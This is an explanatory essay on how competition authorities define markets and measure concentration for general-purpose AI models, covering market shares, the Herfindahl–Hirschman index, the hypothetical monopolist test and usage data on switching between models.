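# Market Definition and Concentration Measurement for General-Purpose AI Models

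## What market shares and concentration indices are meant to show

In competition law, an authority or court defines the relevant market by deciding which products, in which area, compete closely enough to limit one another's prices and quality. To measure concentration, the authority then calculates each firm's share of that market and often combines the shares into one number. Authorities have used both tools for decades in industries such as banking and bread. The tools are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because one model can do many kinds of task and reach its users by several routes. They may also be less suited to the purpose, because much of the worry about concentration in AI is about what an organisation could do with a very capable model, and only a small part is about the price it charges customers.

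### How a model reaches its users

Several kinds of firms are involved in supplying an AI model to users. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, sell specialised processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that contain them. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, uses those computers and a great deal of data to train a model. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. A host runs the model each time a user sends a request, and sells access to it. The host may be the developer itself or a cloud company. Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell access to many models through a single account. Application makers build models into products like search engines and coding tools, whose users may not know which model they are using.

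The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* splits the AI supply chain into five segments (hardware, cloud, data, models, applications) and lists different competition risks for each. The main risk for chips is dependence on a few suppliers, while for applications it is default settings and bundling with existing products. In the model segment, the OECD counted 9 developers offering language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026.

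Users pay for models in several ways. A consumer may subscribe monthly to a chatbot. A business usually pays by the token, a small unit of text, for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the host. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computers can download the model and run it without paying for access.

One developer can use several of these routes at once, as OpenAI did with its GPT models. Around 2024, consumers subscribed to them through ChatGPT. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes how start-ups reached them through OpenAI's API and how Microsoft used them to power Copilot in its search engine, Bing. According to a complaint that Elon Musk filed against OpenAI that year and later withdrew, Microsoft had also integrated GPT-4 into its Office programs. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights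 to itself, while Meta released those of its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) reports that anyone could download, modify and run the Llama models for free, except companies with 700 million or more monthly users.

Revenue figures reflect these routes differently. A ChatGPT subscription counts as OpenAI's revenue. An Office licence counts as Microsoft's, and an outsider can hardly tell how much of that revenue comes from the model. A company that runs Llama on its own machines pays Meta nothing, so its use doesn't appear in any sales figures for models.

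### Market power and the relevant market

Market power is the ability to profitably keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level. A seller lacks this power if raising its price would drive away so many customers that the increase would be unprofitable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, reserves "monopolist" for a firm with significant and durable market power, meaning that it can raise price or exclude competitors over the long term. Durability is uncertain for AI models. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at a given price and finds that a model typically holds that position for only a few months.

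Measuring market power directly requires the firm's costs or good figures for how customers respond to price changes, and authorities seldom have either. Courts therefore rely on circumstantial evidence. *Ecosystems, Antitrust Errors & the Numerator Bias* (Stucke and Ezrachi, 2025) states that most antitrust liability in the United States depends on significant market power, which courts typically infer from the firm's share of a relevant market.

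A high market share indicates market power to the extent that rivals cannot expand and newcomers cannot enter. Suppose a firm with 10% of sales raises its price and all its customers want to leave. Its rivals, which hold the other 90%, must grow by about 11% to serve them, which they can probably manage. If the firm has 80% of sales, its rivals must grow to five times their present size, so most of its customers will have to stay and pay the higher price. For AI models, rivals' ability to expand depends partly on spare computing capacity. A host can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, but it needs more chips to run the model for millions of extra users.

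Calculating a share also requires defining the market, and the definitions can look odd to an outsider. In a 1995 merger case, the US government defined the market as white pan bread, excluding other bread. In a supermarket merger, the market was "premium, natural, and organic supermarkets", which included Whole Foods but not the much larger chains Kroger and Safeway. Whole Foods has a large share of that market but a much smaller share of a wider grocery market. Economists often define markets with the hypothetical monopolist test, in which they ask whether a single seller of everything in a group of products could profitably raise prices a little. Courts also look at practical signs, such as distinct customers and prices.

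How the market is defined can settle a case. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that without a market definition there is no way to measure a defendant's ability to lessen competition. In most US antitrust cases, the court weighs all the circumstances of the conduct, and the plaintiff must first show harm to competition in a properly defined market. Plaintiffs often fail at this stage. According to an amicus brief in Epic Games' suit against Apple, cited by Stucke and Ezrachi, courts have decided 90% of such cases since 1977 at this stage, and 97% of those after 1999. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. The judge found no proof that Meta held a monopoly in social media through its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practitioners. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

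The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 2010 that defining a market to measure a firm's market power is circular, because nobody can pick the right market without already having a view of that power. If he is right, a market share can never contain more information than the analyst had before defining the market, and will often contain less. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that a narrow market definition hides the power that companies like Apple and Google draw from a whole ecosystem of linked products. They are equally wary of courts treating an ecosystem's size as proof of monopoly without asking what constrains it.

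US courts can sometimes decide an antitrust case without defining the market in detail. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the news agency without an elaborate market definition, relying on evidence of its actual position in American news. Stucke and Ezrachi think courts should do this more often. Kaplow's logic is hard to fault, but authorities handle many mergers and need a rule they can apply before a full trial, and market shares give them one. Relying on shares is riskiest when nobody has good data on how customers switch, because the market boundary then rests on judgement and any error in it carries over into the shares.

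### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

A list of shares is awkward to compare across markets, so authorities usually reduce it to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent would score 5,200, twice as much. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero.

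Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. If n firms are equal in size, each has a share of 100/n percent, and the squared shares add up to 10,000/n. The effective number is easier to picture than the HHI. It is about 3.8 for the Justice Department's four firms and about 1.9 for the lopsided four.

When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If a firm with a 20% share buys one with 5%, the index rises by 200 points. If the two 20% firms in the example merged, it would rise by 800 points to 3,400, which corresponds to fewer than three effective firms.

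Because the index squares each firm's share, poor data on small firms has little effect on it. This is useful for AI models, whose market shares the OECD says are difficult to obtain. Fifty firms with 0.2% each hold a tenth of the market between them but add only 2 points to the index. An error in the leader's share has a much larger effect. Putting that share at 50% when it is actually 40% adds 900 points from that term alone, which is enough to move a market across any of the legal thresholds.

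### Where the law draws its lines

The Justice Department and the FTC set the US thresholds for mergers in their joint 2023 Merger Guidelines. Under *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800, equivalent to about five and a half equal firms, is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share above 30%. Companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further they exceed the thresholds. Where shares are hard to measure, the agencies may count the significant competitors instead, an option that could matter for AI.

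The agencies used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 from 1982 until 2010, then relaxed them, so older work on concentration cites other numbers. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the 2010 presumption as an index above 2,500 with a rise of more than 200. A merger that took a market to 2,100 with a rise of 150 would have escaped the presumption in 2015 but triggers it today. The agencies said they returned to the old figures because these better reflect the law and the risks, but they did not set out the evidence. For the 30% rule they cite a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a bank merger, but that merger raised the index by roughly 600 points, far more than the 100 that now suffice. The cut-offs are best read as conventions for deciding which mergers to examine closely, since nothing known about markets changes abruptly at 1,800.

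The FTC confirmed in February 2025, after the change of administration, that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. The Global Legal Post's *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (July 2026) still described them as the framework in use and noted that the agencies had left themselves room to revise them.

Courts assess a firm that has grown large without a merger by its market share instead of the HHI. US courts have no fixed threshold for monopoly power, but the FTC advises that they typically don't find it below 50% of sales. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp cites an appeals court that said a share of 50% "rarely" showed monopoly power, 50% to 70% occasionally did, and anything above 70% was unusually strong evidence. A 2008 Department of Justice report collected rulings in which other appeals courts set the threshold at 70% to 80%.

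European law starts at lower market shares. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September, treat dominance as generally likely above a 50% share and generally unlikely below 40%. Crowell's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) adds that a finding of dominance below 40% remains possible, with particular attention to digital and platform markets. In both the US and the EU, a high share is lawful in itself, and the authority must also show that the firm gained, kept or used its position by improper means.

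### Power over prices and power over outcomes

All of these tools are meant to detect power over price and quality. People who worry about AI safety are mostly concerned with a different kind of power. It is the ability to use AI to impose large, hard-to-reverse outcomes on others, whatever prices the holder can charge. A model that helps its user mount a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon confers some of this power even if it earns no revenue.

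Korinek and Vipra argue that if a developer builds artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to perform any cognitive task a human can, market concentration would probably bring an accumulation of power "far beyond traditional economic domains", into politics and society. Competition policy would then protect against both. The argument has some merit, since revenue pays for computing power, and a sole supplier of the model on which most work depended could dictate terms to nearly everyone. But it concerns a future market that would be "the entire economy", and their data show that commercial position and capability were already moving separately in 2024. By November of that year, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-placed developer's in only about 58% of head-to-head comparisons. OpenAI still kept a large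 lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first.

Market share can also understate a model's importance. If a developer keeps its most capable model for its own use or shares it with only a few partners, the model has few or no sales and a market share close to zero, but it may be the most important model in the world for safety. The OECD lists this kind of selective access as a risk to competition because it can favour large incumbents in fields like cloud computing and cybersecurity.

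The HHI depends only on relative shares, so it doesn't measure what models can do. Five equal developers score 2,000 whether their models can draft letters or disable a power grid. New entry lowers the index and benefits customers, but each entrant with a sufficiently capable model is one more organisation that could cause serious harm. This conflict is sharpest with open-weight release. Korinek and Vipra observe that Meta's release of Llama reduced the model's price to zero, the best possible result for consumers by the usual economic standard, but they warn that releasing a highly capable model in the same way may at some point carry safety risks.

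## Drawing the market when one model has many uses

A market for AI models might cover all paid access to large language models, only the most capable ones, or only coding assistants. It might also include search engines, translation agencies and other services that do work a model can do. OpenAI's market share would differ under each definition.

The usual method for defining a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. Stucke and Ezrachi grant that it may work for bread, facial tissue and gypsum board. Those products have a visible price and a narrow range of uses, but a general-purpose model often has neither.

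### The test step by step

The economist starts with a narrow group of products and supposes that a single firm controls all of them. The economist then predicts what would happen if that firm imposed what lawyers call a "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price" (SSNIP). If so many customers would buy elsewhere that the increase would lose money, the group is too narrow. The economist then adds the products those customers would turn to and repeats the test until the increase would be profitable.

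The Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, assumes that the imaginary firm maximises its profit, faces no price regulation and is the only present and future seller of the products in the group. It also assumes that the terms for all other products stay fixed. The test is met if the firm would raise the price of even one product in the group. US agencies often use an increase of 5%, and the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) gives a normal range of 5 to 10%.

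Whether the increase pays depends on the seller's margin, meaning the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, as a share of the price. A firm with a high margin loses a lot of profit with each customer who leaves, so it can afford to lose few of them. Write m for the margin, t for the price rise as a share of the old price, and L for the share of sales lost. Each unit earned m before the rise and earns m + t after it. Profit stays the same when

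(1 − L)(m + t) = m, which gives L = t / (t + m)

This value of L is the critical loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group consists of several coding models sold at $10 per million tokens, and that each million tokens costs $4 to produce. The margin is 60%. A 5% price rise lifts the profit on each million tokens from $6.00 to $6.50, so the seller breaks even if it keeps 92.3% of its sales, which makes the critical loss 7.7%. If the economist predicts that 12% of sales would go elsewhere, perhaps to older models, the rise would be unprofitable and the economist adds those models to the group.

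| Margin | Critical loss, 5% rise | Critical loss, 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

High margins usually point to narrow markets, even though the table shows that a small loss of sales is enough to defeat a price rise on high-margin products. The Department of Justice warns against treating that small critical loss as evidence of a wide market. A firm that can sustain a high margin normally has customers who don't react much to price, so the predicted loss should be small too. A firm that already sets the most profitable price would lose roughly t/m of its sales if it alone raised its price by t. At a 60% margin and a 5% rise, that is 8.3%. A single owner that raises all the prices in the group together keeps the customers who would otherwise have moved from one product in the group to another. If 7.7% of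 the departing customers would have made such a move, the group's loss falls from 8.3% to 7.7% and the owner breaks even. With similar products and roughly linear demand, the share of departing customers that the group must recapture equals the critical loss, which is small when margins are high.

This reasoning assumes that each developer sets the price that maximises its current profit, but in November 2024 Korinek and Vipra described leading developers' prices as barely covering their variable costs. As the margin approaches zero, the critical loss approaches 100%, so a seller could profit from a price rise even if it lost nearly all its customers. At a margin of 0.1%, the critical loss from a 5% rise is 98%. A model with near-perfect substitutes would lose about that share of its customers, so the market definition would depend on whether the economist predicted a loss of 97% or 99%,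 which no available data could settle.

A market also has a geographic boundary, which economists can find with the same test. A country qualifies as a market if a firm that was the only seller there could profitably raise prices to local customers. Transport costs often determine the boundary for cement, but they hardly matter for a model that users reach over the internet. Language, regulation and trade barriers may still divide customers, and the European Commission cautions that when a firm describes its market as global, this proves little about what European customers can buy instead.

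### One model, many sets of substitutes

A single model can correct a manuscript, plan a holiday, find errors in computer code and give health advice. Someone planning a holiday can go back to a search engine, and a company with contracts to translate can hire a translator, but a firm whose software sends a model thousands of files to sort overnight may have no alternative except another model.

Averaging over these uses can produce a market that suits none of them. Suppose one seller controlled every large language model, earned a 60% margin and raised its price by 5%. The increase would be profitable only if the seller lost less than 7.7% of its sales. Half of its sales are to programmers, who would cut their purchases by 2%, and half are to people looking things up, who would move 20% of theirs to a search engine. The overall loss would be 11%, so the increase would be unprofitable and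 the market would be widened to include search engines. But search engines are little use to the programmers, and a seller that could charge them separately would profit greatly from the increase.

The market definition can also depend on whose conduct the authority is examining. The European Commission notes that one firm may constrain another without being constrained by it in return. In one Austrian merger, the Commission started from mobile data services and found that fixed internet lines were a poor substitute. In a later Austrian merger, it considered whether households could replace a fixed line at home with a mobile connection, and put both in one market. Similarly, an authority might include chatbots in the market in a case against a search engine but exclude search engines in a case against a chatbot developer.

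The assumption of a single seller fits open-weight models poorly. The imaginary monopolist could control every host that sells access to such a model, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded. A company with its own computers could keep running its copy at the same cost as before. The economist has to treat this self-supply as an alternative outside the group, even though the model is the same. It is a stronger alternative when more customers have the chips and staff to run a model themselves.

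### Users who pay nothing

Many people use chatbots for free, and raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. The European Commission says that a free product can still have a relevant market, but accepts that the price test is hard to apply to it. Authorities have therefore turned to a version based on quality, known as SSNDQ, in which economists assume a small but lasting decline in quality.

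The Commission used this version in its case against Google over Android, the phone operating system. It assessed whether phone makers, users and app developers would switch from Android's app stores to those of other licensable systems if the quality of Android's stores fell slightly. The EU's General Court accepted the exercise as relevant evidence in 2022 and held that the Commission did not have to quantify the decline. US agencies have similarly widened their own test to cover any "worsening of terms", including poorer service and less innovation. An article in ProMarket links the change to new business models that keep altering what firms compete on.

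For a chatbot, a decline in quality could mean fewer messages per day, slower answers or a smaller model behind the same name. A developer can cut the daily message limit by 5%, but a 5% decline in answer quality has no clear meaning. The Commission uses the quality test to guide qualitative judgement and does not usually calculate whether the decline would be profitable.

The calculation is possible in principle. Suppose a free user brings the developer v dollars a month, through advertising and the chance of a later subscription, and costs c dollars to serve. If a tighter message limit saves s dollars for each user who stays, the critical loss is s / (s + v − c). This is the earlier formula with the saving in place of the price rise and the user's net value in place of the margin. With a value of $1.00, a cost of $0.60 and a saving of $0.10, the developer can lose 20% of its free users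 before it is worse off. If the value is only $0.60, it can lose all of them and be no worse off. But the critical loss is very sensitive to v, which consists largely of future income that the developer hopes for and may only be guessing at.

Another version of the test replaces the price rise with an increase in what users give up besides money, such as time, attention or personal data. Waiting times and advertisements can be counted, but a 5% increase in advertising cannot be applied to a chatbot that has none. Users also differ greatly in how much they mind handing over data.

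Advertising gives a chatbot a second group of customers. If the chatbot gets worse, it loses users and becomes less attractive to advertisers, and when they leave there is less money to improve it. The Commission may define one market for the whole platform, as it did for the job seekers and recruiters on LinkedIn, or one for each side, as it did for card payments in its Mastercard case. Separate markets make sense when the two groups have different alternatives. A chatbot's users might switch to a search engine or a rival chatbot, while its advertisers could switch to television.

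According to *Where Markets Meet Their Boundaries*, a commentary on the Commission's notice by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the evidence on free products may include their functions, what users intend to do with them and how hard it is to switch. An authority can collect this evidence for chatbots, and it will show which products are plausible alternatives but not how many users would switch.

### Which price to raise

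Paying customers do face a price, but it may be falling too fast for a 5% rise to be visible. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. If prices had fallen steadily, by about 12% a month, a seller that made every cut 12 days late would always have charged about 5% more than it otherwise would. Actual prices fall in steps, when a developer releases a model or changes its price list, so nobody could find a 12-day delay in the records.

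US agencies partly allow for this. If they expect innovation or entry to change prices, they may compare the hypothetical monopolist's price with the expected future price instead of the current one. The economist must then forecast the price of AI models to within a few percent. In 2023, this would have required predicting the 92% fall.

Over the same period, OpenAI's models also became more than three times as fast and could take in 16 times as much text. Users' ratings in blind comparisons rose from 1,186 to 1,340, which means they would prefer the newer model about 71% of the time. Adjusting the price for these improvements requires judging how much they are worth, which differs by use. A lawyer with a long contract may gain a great deal from being able to enter more text, but a person asking for a recipe gains nothing.

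The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a task. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and finishes a coding job in 20,000 tokens, while another charges $4 and needs 80,000 because it works through more intermediate steps. The job costs 20 cents with the first model and 32 cents with the second, even though the second model's tokens are 60% cheaper. If a model fails more often, the customer must also pay to check and repeat its work. A developer can therefore raise the price of a task without changing its listed prices, by releasing a model that uses more tokens. Korinek and Vipra make the related point that the cost of replacing workers depends on how much model use an hour of human work requires.

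The analyst must also choose which firm's price to raise. Suppose an application costs its users $20 a month and its maker spends $2 of that on tokens. A 5% rise in the token price adds 10 cents, or 0.5% of what the user pays, which hardly any users would notice. A 5% rise in the application's price adds a dollar. US and EU agencies can apply the rise to the value added by the firms under examination instead of to the whole price. The Department of Justice gives the example of an oil pipeline, whose implicit price is the difference between the price of oil at its two ends. No such difference is visible for a model inside an office suite, because Microsoft doesn't buy the suite without the model and resell it with the model included.

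### Prices that are already too high or too low

Even a perfect measurement can mislead if market power has already raised the price. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would lose too many customers to be profitable. If an economist applies the test at that price, a further 5% increase will be unprofitable, and the products customers would switch to will seem to belong in the market. The monopolist's share of this wider market may look harmless. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court placed du Pont's cellophane in the same market as other wrapping materials.

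The fallacy matters most when an authority is assessing whether a firm is already dominant. In a merger case, the authority asks whether the deal would weaken competition from its current level, so the current price is usually the right starting point. In a dominance case, the European Commission may start from the price that would prevail under effective competition, or rely on other evidence. Authorities can therefore correctly place the same product in a narrow market in one case and a wide one in another.

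The competitive price of an AI model is hard to determine because training is a large fixed cost, while running the model costs little by comparison. If competition pushed the price down to the marginal cost of running the model, as Korinek and Vipra thought was nearly happening in 2024, developers could not recover what they had spent on training. A price high enough to cover training is above marginal cost but may include no excess profit.

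The opposite error, drawing the market too narrowly, is at least as likely while developers are spending investors' money to win users. If the current price is below a sustainable level, a 5% increase is easy to impose and a narrow group passes the test. Korinek and Vipra mention some signs that developers were pricing below cost, but add that this is hard to establish in a young industry with high fixed costs. A market drawn in such a period could become too narrow once subsidies end and customers compare prices more carefully.

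### Markets for particular customers

The most direct way to handle a model with many uses is to define a separate market for each group of customers that a seller could treat differently. The Department of Justice requires that the seller be able to offer the group different terms and that the group be unable to avoid those terms by buying through other customers. The Commission also requires that the difference in treatment be lasting.

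Authorities could plainly define a market around some AI customers. A developer that negotiates with a bank or a defence ministry knows who it is dealing with and can restrict resale by contract. Where sellers negotiate prices individually, US agencies accept that a market can be as narrow as a single customer. Developers that sell tokens at a posted price have less scope to target particular customers, since a programmer and a novelist pay the same price and aggregators like OpenRouter can resell access. If all customers choose from the same menu, authorities normally define separate markets for the products on it instead, as the Commission may do with business and economy airline tickets. A premium coding subscription could then be its own market, even if some buyers used it to write novels.

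The drawback of defining markets by use is that it produces many small ones. Each needs its own data on sales and switching, broken down by what customers use the model for, and the hosts and developers that hold this data have little reason to publish it. A new release can also move the market boundaries within months, for instance by making a general model good enough to replace a specialised one.

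European authorities can put some uses back into one market by considering supply substitution, the ability of sellers to switch quickly from one product to another. The European Commission once placed different grades of stainless steel in a single market, even though customers could not use them for the same purposes, because manufacturers could change grades quickly and cheaply on the same equipment. A general-purpose model seems an extreme case, since a host can answer a translation request and a coding request on the same chips a second apart.

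The comparison has limits. The Commission requires that most, if not all, suppliers be able to switch between the products in the short term without significant extra investment. It declined to put two kinds of coated steel in one market when only one competing supplier could make both on the same line. Most developers can offer some coding help, but only a few may offer help that a professional would pay for, and raising a model to that level can require further training. The US agencies define markets by customers' options alone and consider suppliers' responses later, including when they calculate shares. An American and a European authority with identical evidence could therefore draw different markets for the same model.

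### Clusters, bundles and one-stop shops

When many small markets have similar competitive conditions, an authority can analyse them together as a cluster. US agencies may put treatment for broken legs and treatment for heart attacks in a cluster market for acute hospital care if the same hospitals compete for both on similar terms, even though one treatment can't substitute for the other. An authority could likewise combine summarising, translating and drafting if the same few developers supplied all three in roughly the same proportions.

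A cluster market hides differences in developers' market shares between uses. Suppose a developer has 80% of sales for coding and 20% for everything else, and coding makes up a quarter of all sales. Its share of the cluster is 35%, below the level at which the EU generally finds dominance, even though programmers may have no alternative. Uses also don't belong in one cluster if human workers compete with the model in only some of them, for example if translators limit what the developer can charge for translation but nobody limits what it can charge for sorting files.

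Clusters also give the authority some discretion over the outcome. The Mercatus Center's *Gerrymandering Redux*, a critique of the draft 2023 guidelines, notes that the Supreme Court once accepted a cluster called "commercial banking" and argues that the Court in those years accepted whatever market the government proposed. A cluster of "generative AI services" would be open to the same criticism unless the authority had compared competitive conditions across the main uses.

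Consumer chatbots may be better described as one-stop shops. Supermarket customers can buy bread from a baker and meat from a butcher, but many value getting everything in one place. US agencies may define a market that contains only supermarkets, even when the specialists are significant competitors. A person who pays for a chatbot buys one subscription for recipes, letters and homework, and may not want a separate tool for each. If so, general chatbots could form a market that excludes translation apps and search engines. The evidence would have to show that a single owner of all the chatbots could raise the subscription price without losing too many people to specialised tools.

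Markets are also hard to define when customers get the model bundled with another product. In September 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) noted that Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for an AI assistant in its office programs and that Google planned to charge the same. The paper left open whether the assistant was an improvement to an office suite or a separate product tied to it, as Microsoft had tied Internet Explorer to Windows 95. Under US guidelines, a market can consist of bundles alone or also include the separate components. Microsoft's rivals are other makers of office software if the assistant is a feature, but include every developer whose model could do the same work if it is a separate product.

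### Practical signs and the European notice

Authorities that cannot carry out the price test often rely on the "practical indicia" listed in the US Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision. These include whether the industry treats a product as a separate category, and whether the product has distinct uses, customers, prices, production facilities or specialised sellers. Courts have used these indicia, or the price test, to place products that have similar functions in separate markets. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a court that found a market for fountain pens costing $50 to $400, and another that put a branded blood-thinning drug and its chemically identical generic version in different markets.

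By this standard, the most capable AI models arguably form a market of their own, since developers and customers talk about frontier models as a category and public leaderboards rank them. Such categories are easy to identify, but it is hard to test whether one is a separate market. Stucke and Ezrachi describe how a court once found that all grades of ice cream compete with one another, while the FTC later alleged a separate market for "superpremium" ice cream. Similar arguments would arise over how high a model must score on a leaderboard to count as frontier.

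The 2023 US guidelines give practical indicia the same status as the hypothetical monopolist test. They also allow the agencies to rely on direct evidence that two merging firms compete, even if the market's outer boundary is unclear. Jacobson, in a history of the US guidelines, objects that the monopolist test had given the agencies a consistent, though never precise, method for decades, and that this seemed to end in 2023. That is a real loss for products with good price data, but for AI models the test would be less consistent than it appears, because its result depends heavily on the choice of price, margin and date.

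The European Commission's notice says that in most cases the price test serves only as a way of interpreting other evidence, and that the Commission has no duty to carry it out. The Commission looks at past switching, surveys, firms' internal documents and which rivals a firm monitors. It also leaves the market undefined when its decision would be the same under every plausible definition. This practice suits AI models when a developer's share stays below 20%, or stays above 60%, however the market is drawn. The notice gives no rule for choosing a definition in the harder cases, where the share moves from 20% to 60% depending on the definition.

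### Markets for models that do not exist yet

Developers compete to build the next model as well as to sell the current one. The Department of Justice therefore allows the agencies to define a market around the products that successful research would produce. In a case involving Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment, a court accepted such a market based on what developers were reasonably trying to achieve.

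The Commission distinguishes research by how close it is to a product. A medicine in clinical trials has a known purpose, so the Commission can place it in a market with the drugs it might replace. Early research may lead to many different products, so the Commission can draw boundaries around the research itself. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged, the Commission examined price competition in national markets for crop-protection products, and research competition in broader "innovation spaces" that covered at least the European Economic Area.

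The developer of a large AI model in training knows roughly when it will be ready but not everything it will be able to do. A market for frontier research would at least include the models that companies keep for their own use. Those models could decide which developer wins. Korinek and Vipra argue that a developer with better internal models will make faster progress on the next version, and could keep extending its lead unless further progress becomes too difficult.

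This approach provides no sales from which to calculate shares. The authority must instead count capable organisations, or compare their inputs and past results, and predict which of them will keep competing. Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in 2023, so a list of competitors drawn up in spring 2023 would have left out a company that soon became a leader.

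### Where scholars put the edges

Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) draw the widest markets, in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the Justice Department that argues against early intervention in AI. They argue that there is no single AI market because chips, data, models and applications are different products, and each kind of application may compete with products that contain no AI. In their view, language models compete with translators, writers and customer-service staff, while data-analysis systems compete with ordinary statistics and human analysts. They argue that an authority that ignores these alternatives will exaggerate the power of AI companies. A chapter from the same centre, *What Is the Relevant Product Market in AI?*, proposes comparing AI with the tasks that human intelligence performs.

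They are right that the label "AI" does not define a market, and that it helps to ask who the customer is and whether AI has made the product distinct. AI-assisted spell-checking, one of their examples, probably still competes with ordinary spell-checking. Human labour constrains model prices less than they suggest. If a model translates a page for 5 cents and a person charges $20, a 5% rise in the model's price adds a quarter of a cent, and no customer will hire the person because of it. Human workers limit a model's price only where they cost about the same as the model or do the work noticeably better.

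This argument also contains a version of the cellophane fallacy. A monopolist of AI models would want to raise the price of each task until customers began to find human workers attractive. An economist would see customers switching to people at that price and conclude that models and people were in one market. Evidence that human labour constrains AI prices is therefore reassuring only if those prices are still close to competitive levels.

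Vipra and Korinek divided the market by capability. In 2023 they expected the market for the most advanced models to be concentrated, with a few dominant firms setting the price, because few organisations had the necessary computing power and talent. They expected much stronger competition among firms with less advanced models, which would compete for the remaining customers. Fourteen months later they reported that competition among the leading models was fierce and that the top four were close substitutes. Their forecast of concentration had failed in the short run, but that failure does not settle whether the most advanced models form a separate market, since a separate market can have many sellers.

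Whether models of different quality belong in one market depends on how many customers would accept an older model to save money. Some users of the best model might switch to the second tier, and some users of the second tier to small open-weight models. The European Commission calls this a chain of substitution and will in principle put both ends of a chain in one market, but it has generally refused to do so in practice. It rejected a chain linking different types of airline ticket because prices at the two ends were far apart and did not move together. An economist could apply the same check to AI models, although a common fall in computing costs would make all their prices move together for reasons unrelated to competition. Measurements of how customers switch between models would be more informative.

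A frontier market would also need constant revision, because a model can be at the frontier in January and ordinary by autumn without changing. If the boundary is a fixed level of capability, the market gains sellers as the technology spreads. By Korinek and Vipra's account, a market drawn at the level of the original GPT-4 would have gone from one seller to more than a dozen in the 14 months to November 2024. If the boundary moves with the best model, the number of sellers depends on how far behind that model the authority allows others to be, since three developers may be within a few months of the leader and ten within a year.

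Like Manne and colleagues, Stucke and Ezrachi worry about narrow markets, but they expect the opposite harm. They argue that both the monopolist test and the practical indicia tend to produce narrow markets, and that courts then look for power, harm and a remedy only inside those markets. A company that owns a phone operating system, a search engine, an office suite and a model may have a modest share of each market in which its model competes, even though its control of the other products lets it decide which model most people see first.

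Their concern applies well to Google and Microsoft, but much less to a developer such as Anthropic, which has no phone system or office suite of its own. An authority can keep the market for models and treat control of a default setting as separate evidence of power within it. This is more workable than replacing the market with the whole ecosystem of linked products, since nobody has a test for where an ecosystem ends. For a model built into an office suite, the authority would need to know how many workers ever try a different model, and whether they would do so if the built-in one became slightly worse.

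## What usage data show about substitution between models

No public data show how many office workers would stop using a built-in model if it became slightly worse. The evidence is better for programmers and businesses that buy access by the token, because the aggregator OpenRouter publishes prices and token counts for hundreds of models. An authority would want to estimate the own-price elasticity and the diversion ratio from such records. The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when its price rises by 1%, and the diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a given rival.

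### Two sets of records

The most detailed public study is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They built a daily record of prices, speeds and token counts from OpenRouter's web pages, collected partly through the Internet Archive. The record has no gaps from January 2025 onwards. They also used records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which show how many tokens each business customer sent to each model each day from July 2023 to June 2025. They compared the models' quality using an index of eight benchmark tests compiled by Artificial Analysis.

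OpenRouter offers nearly every model available through an API, but its pages mostly show totals rather than individual customers' choices. Its customers are mainly app developers, many at young companies, and nearly half of recent use was for programming. Azure's records track individual firms, which are probably larger and more established, but in those years Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models. Two of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and a third had a position at Amazon.

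The authors called their elasticities preliminary. In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis that uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract mentions neither the elasticities nor the findings on how many models each firm uses.

### Large discounts that left most customers in place

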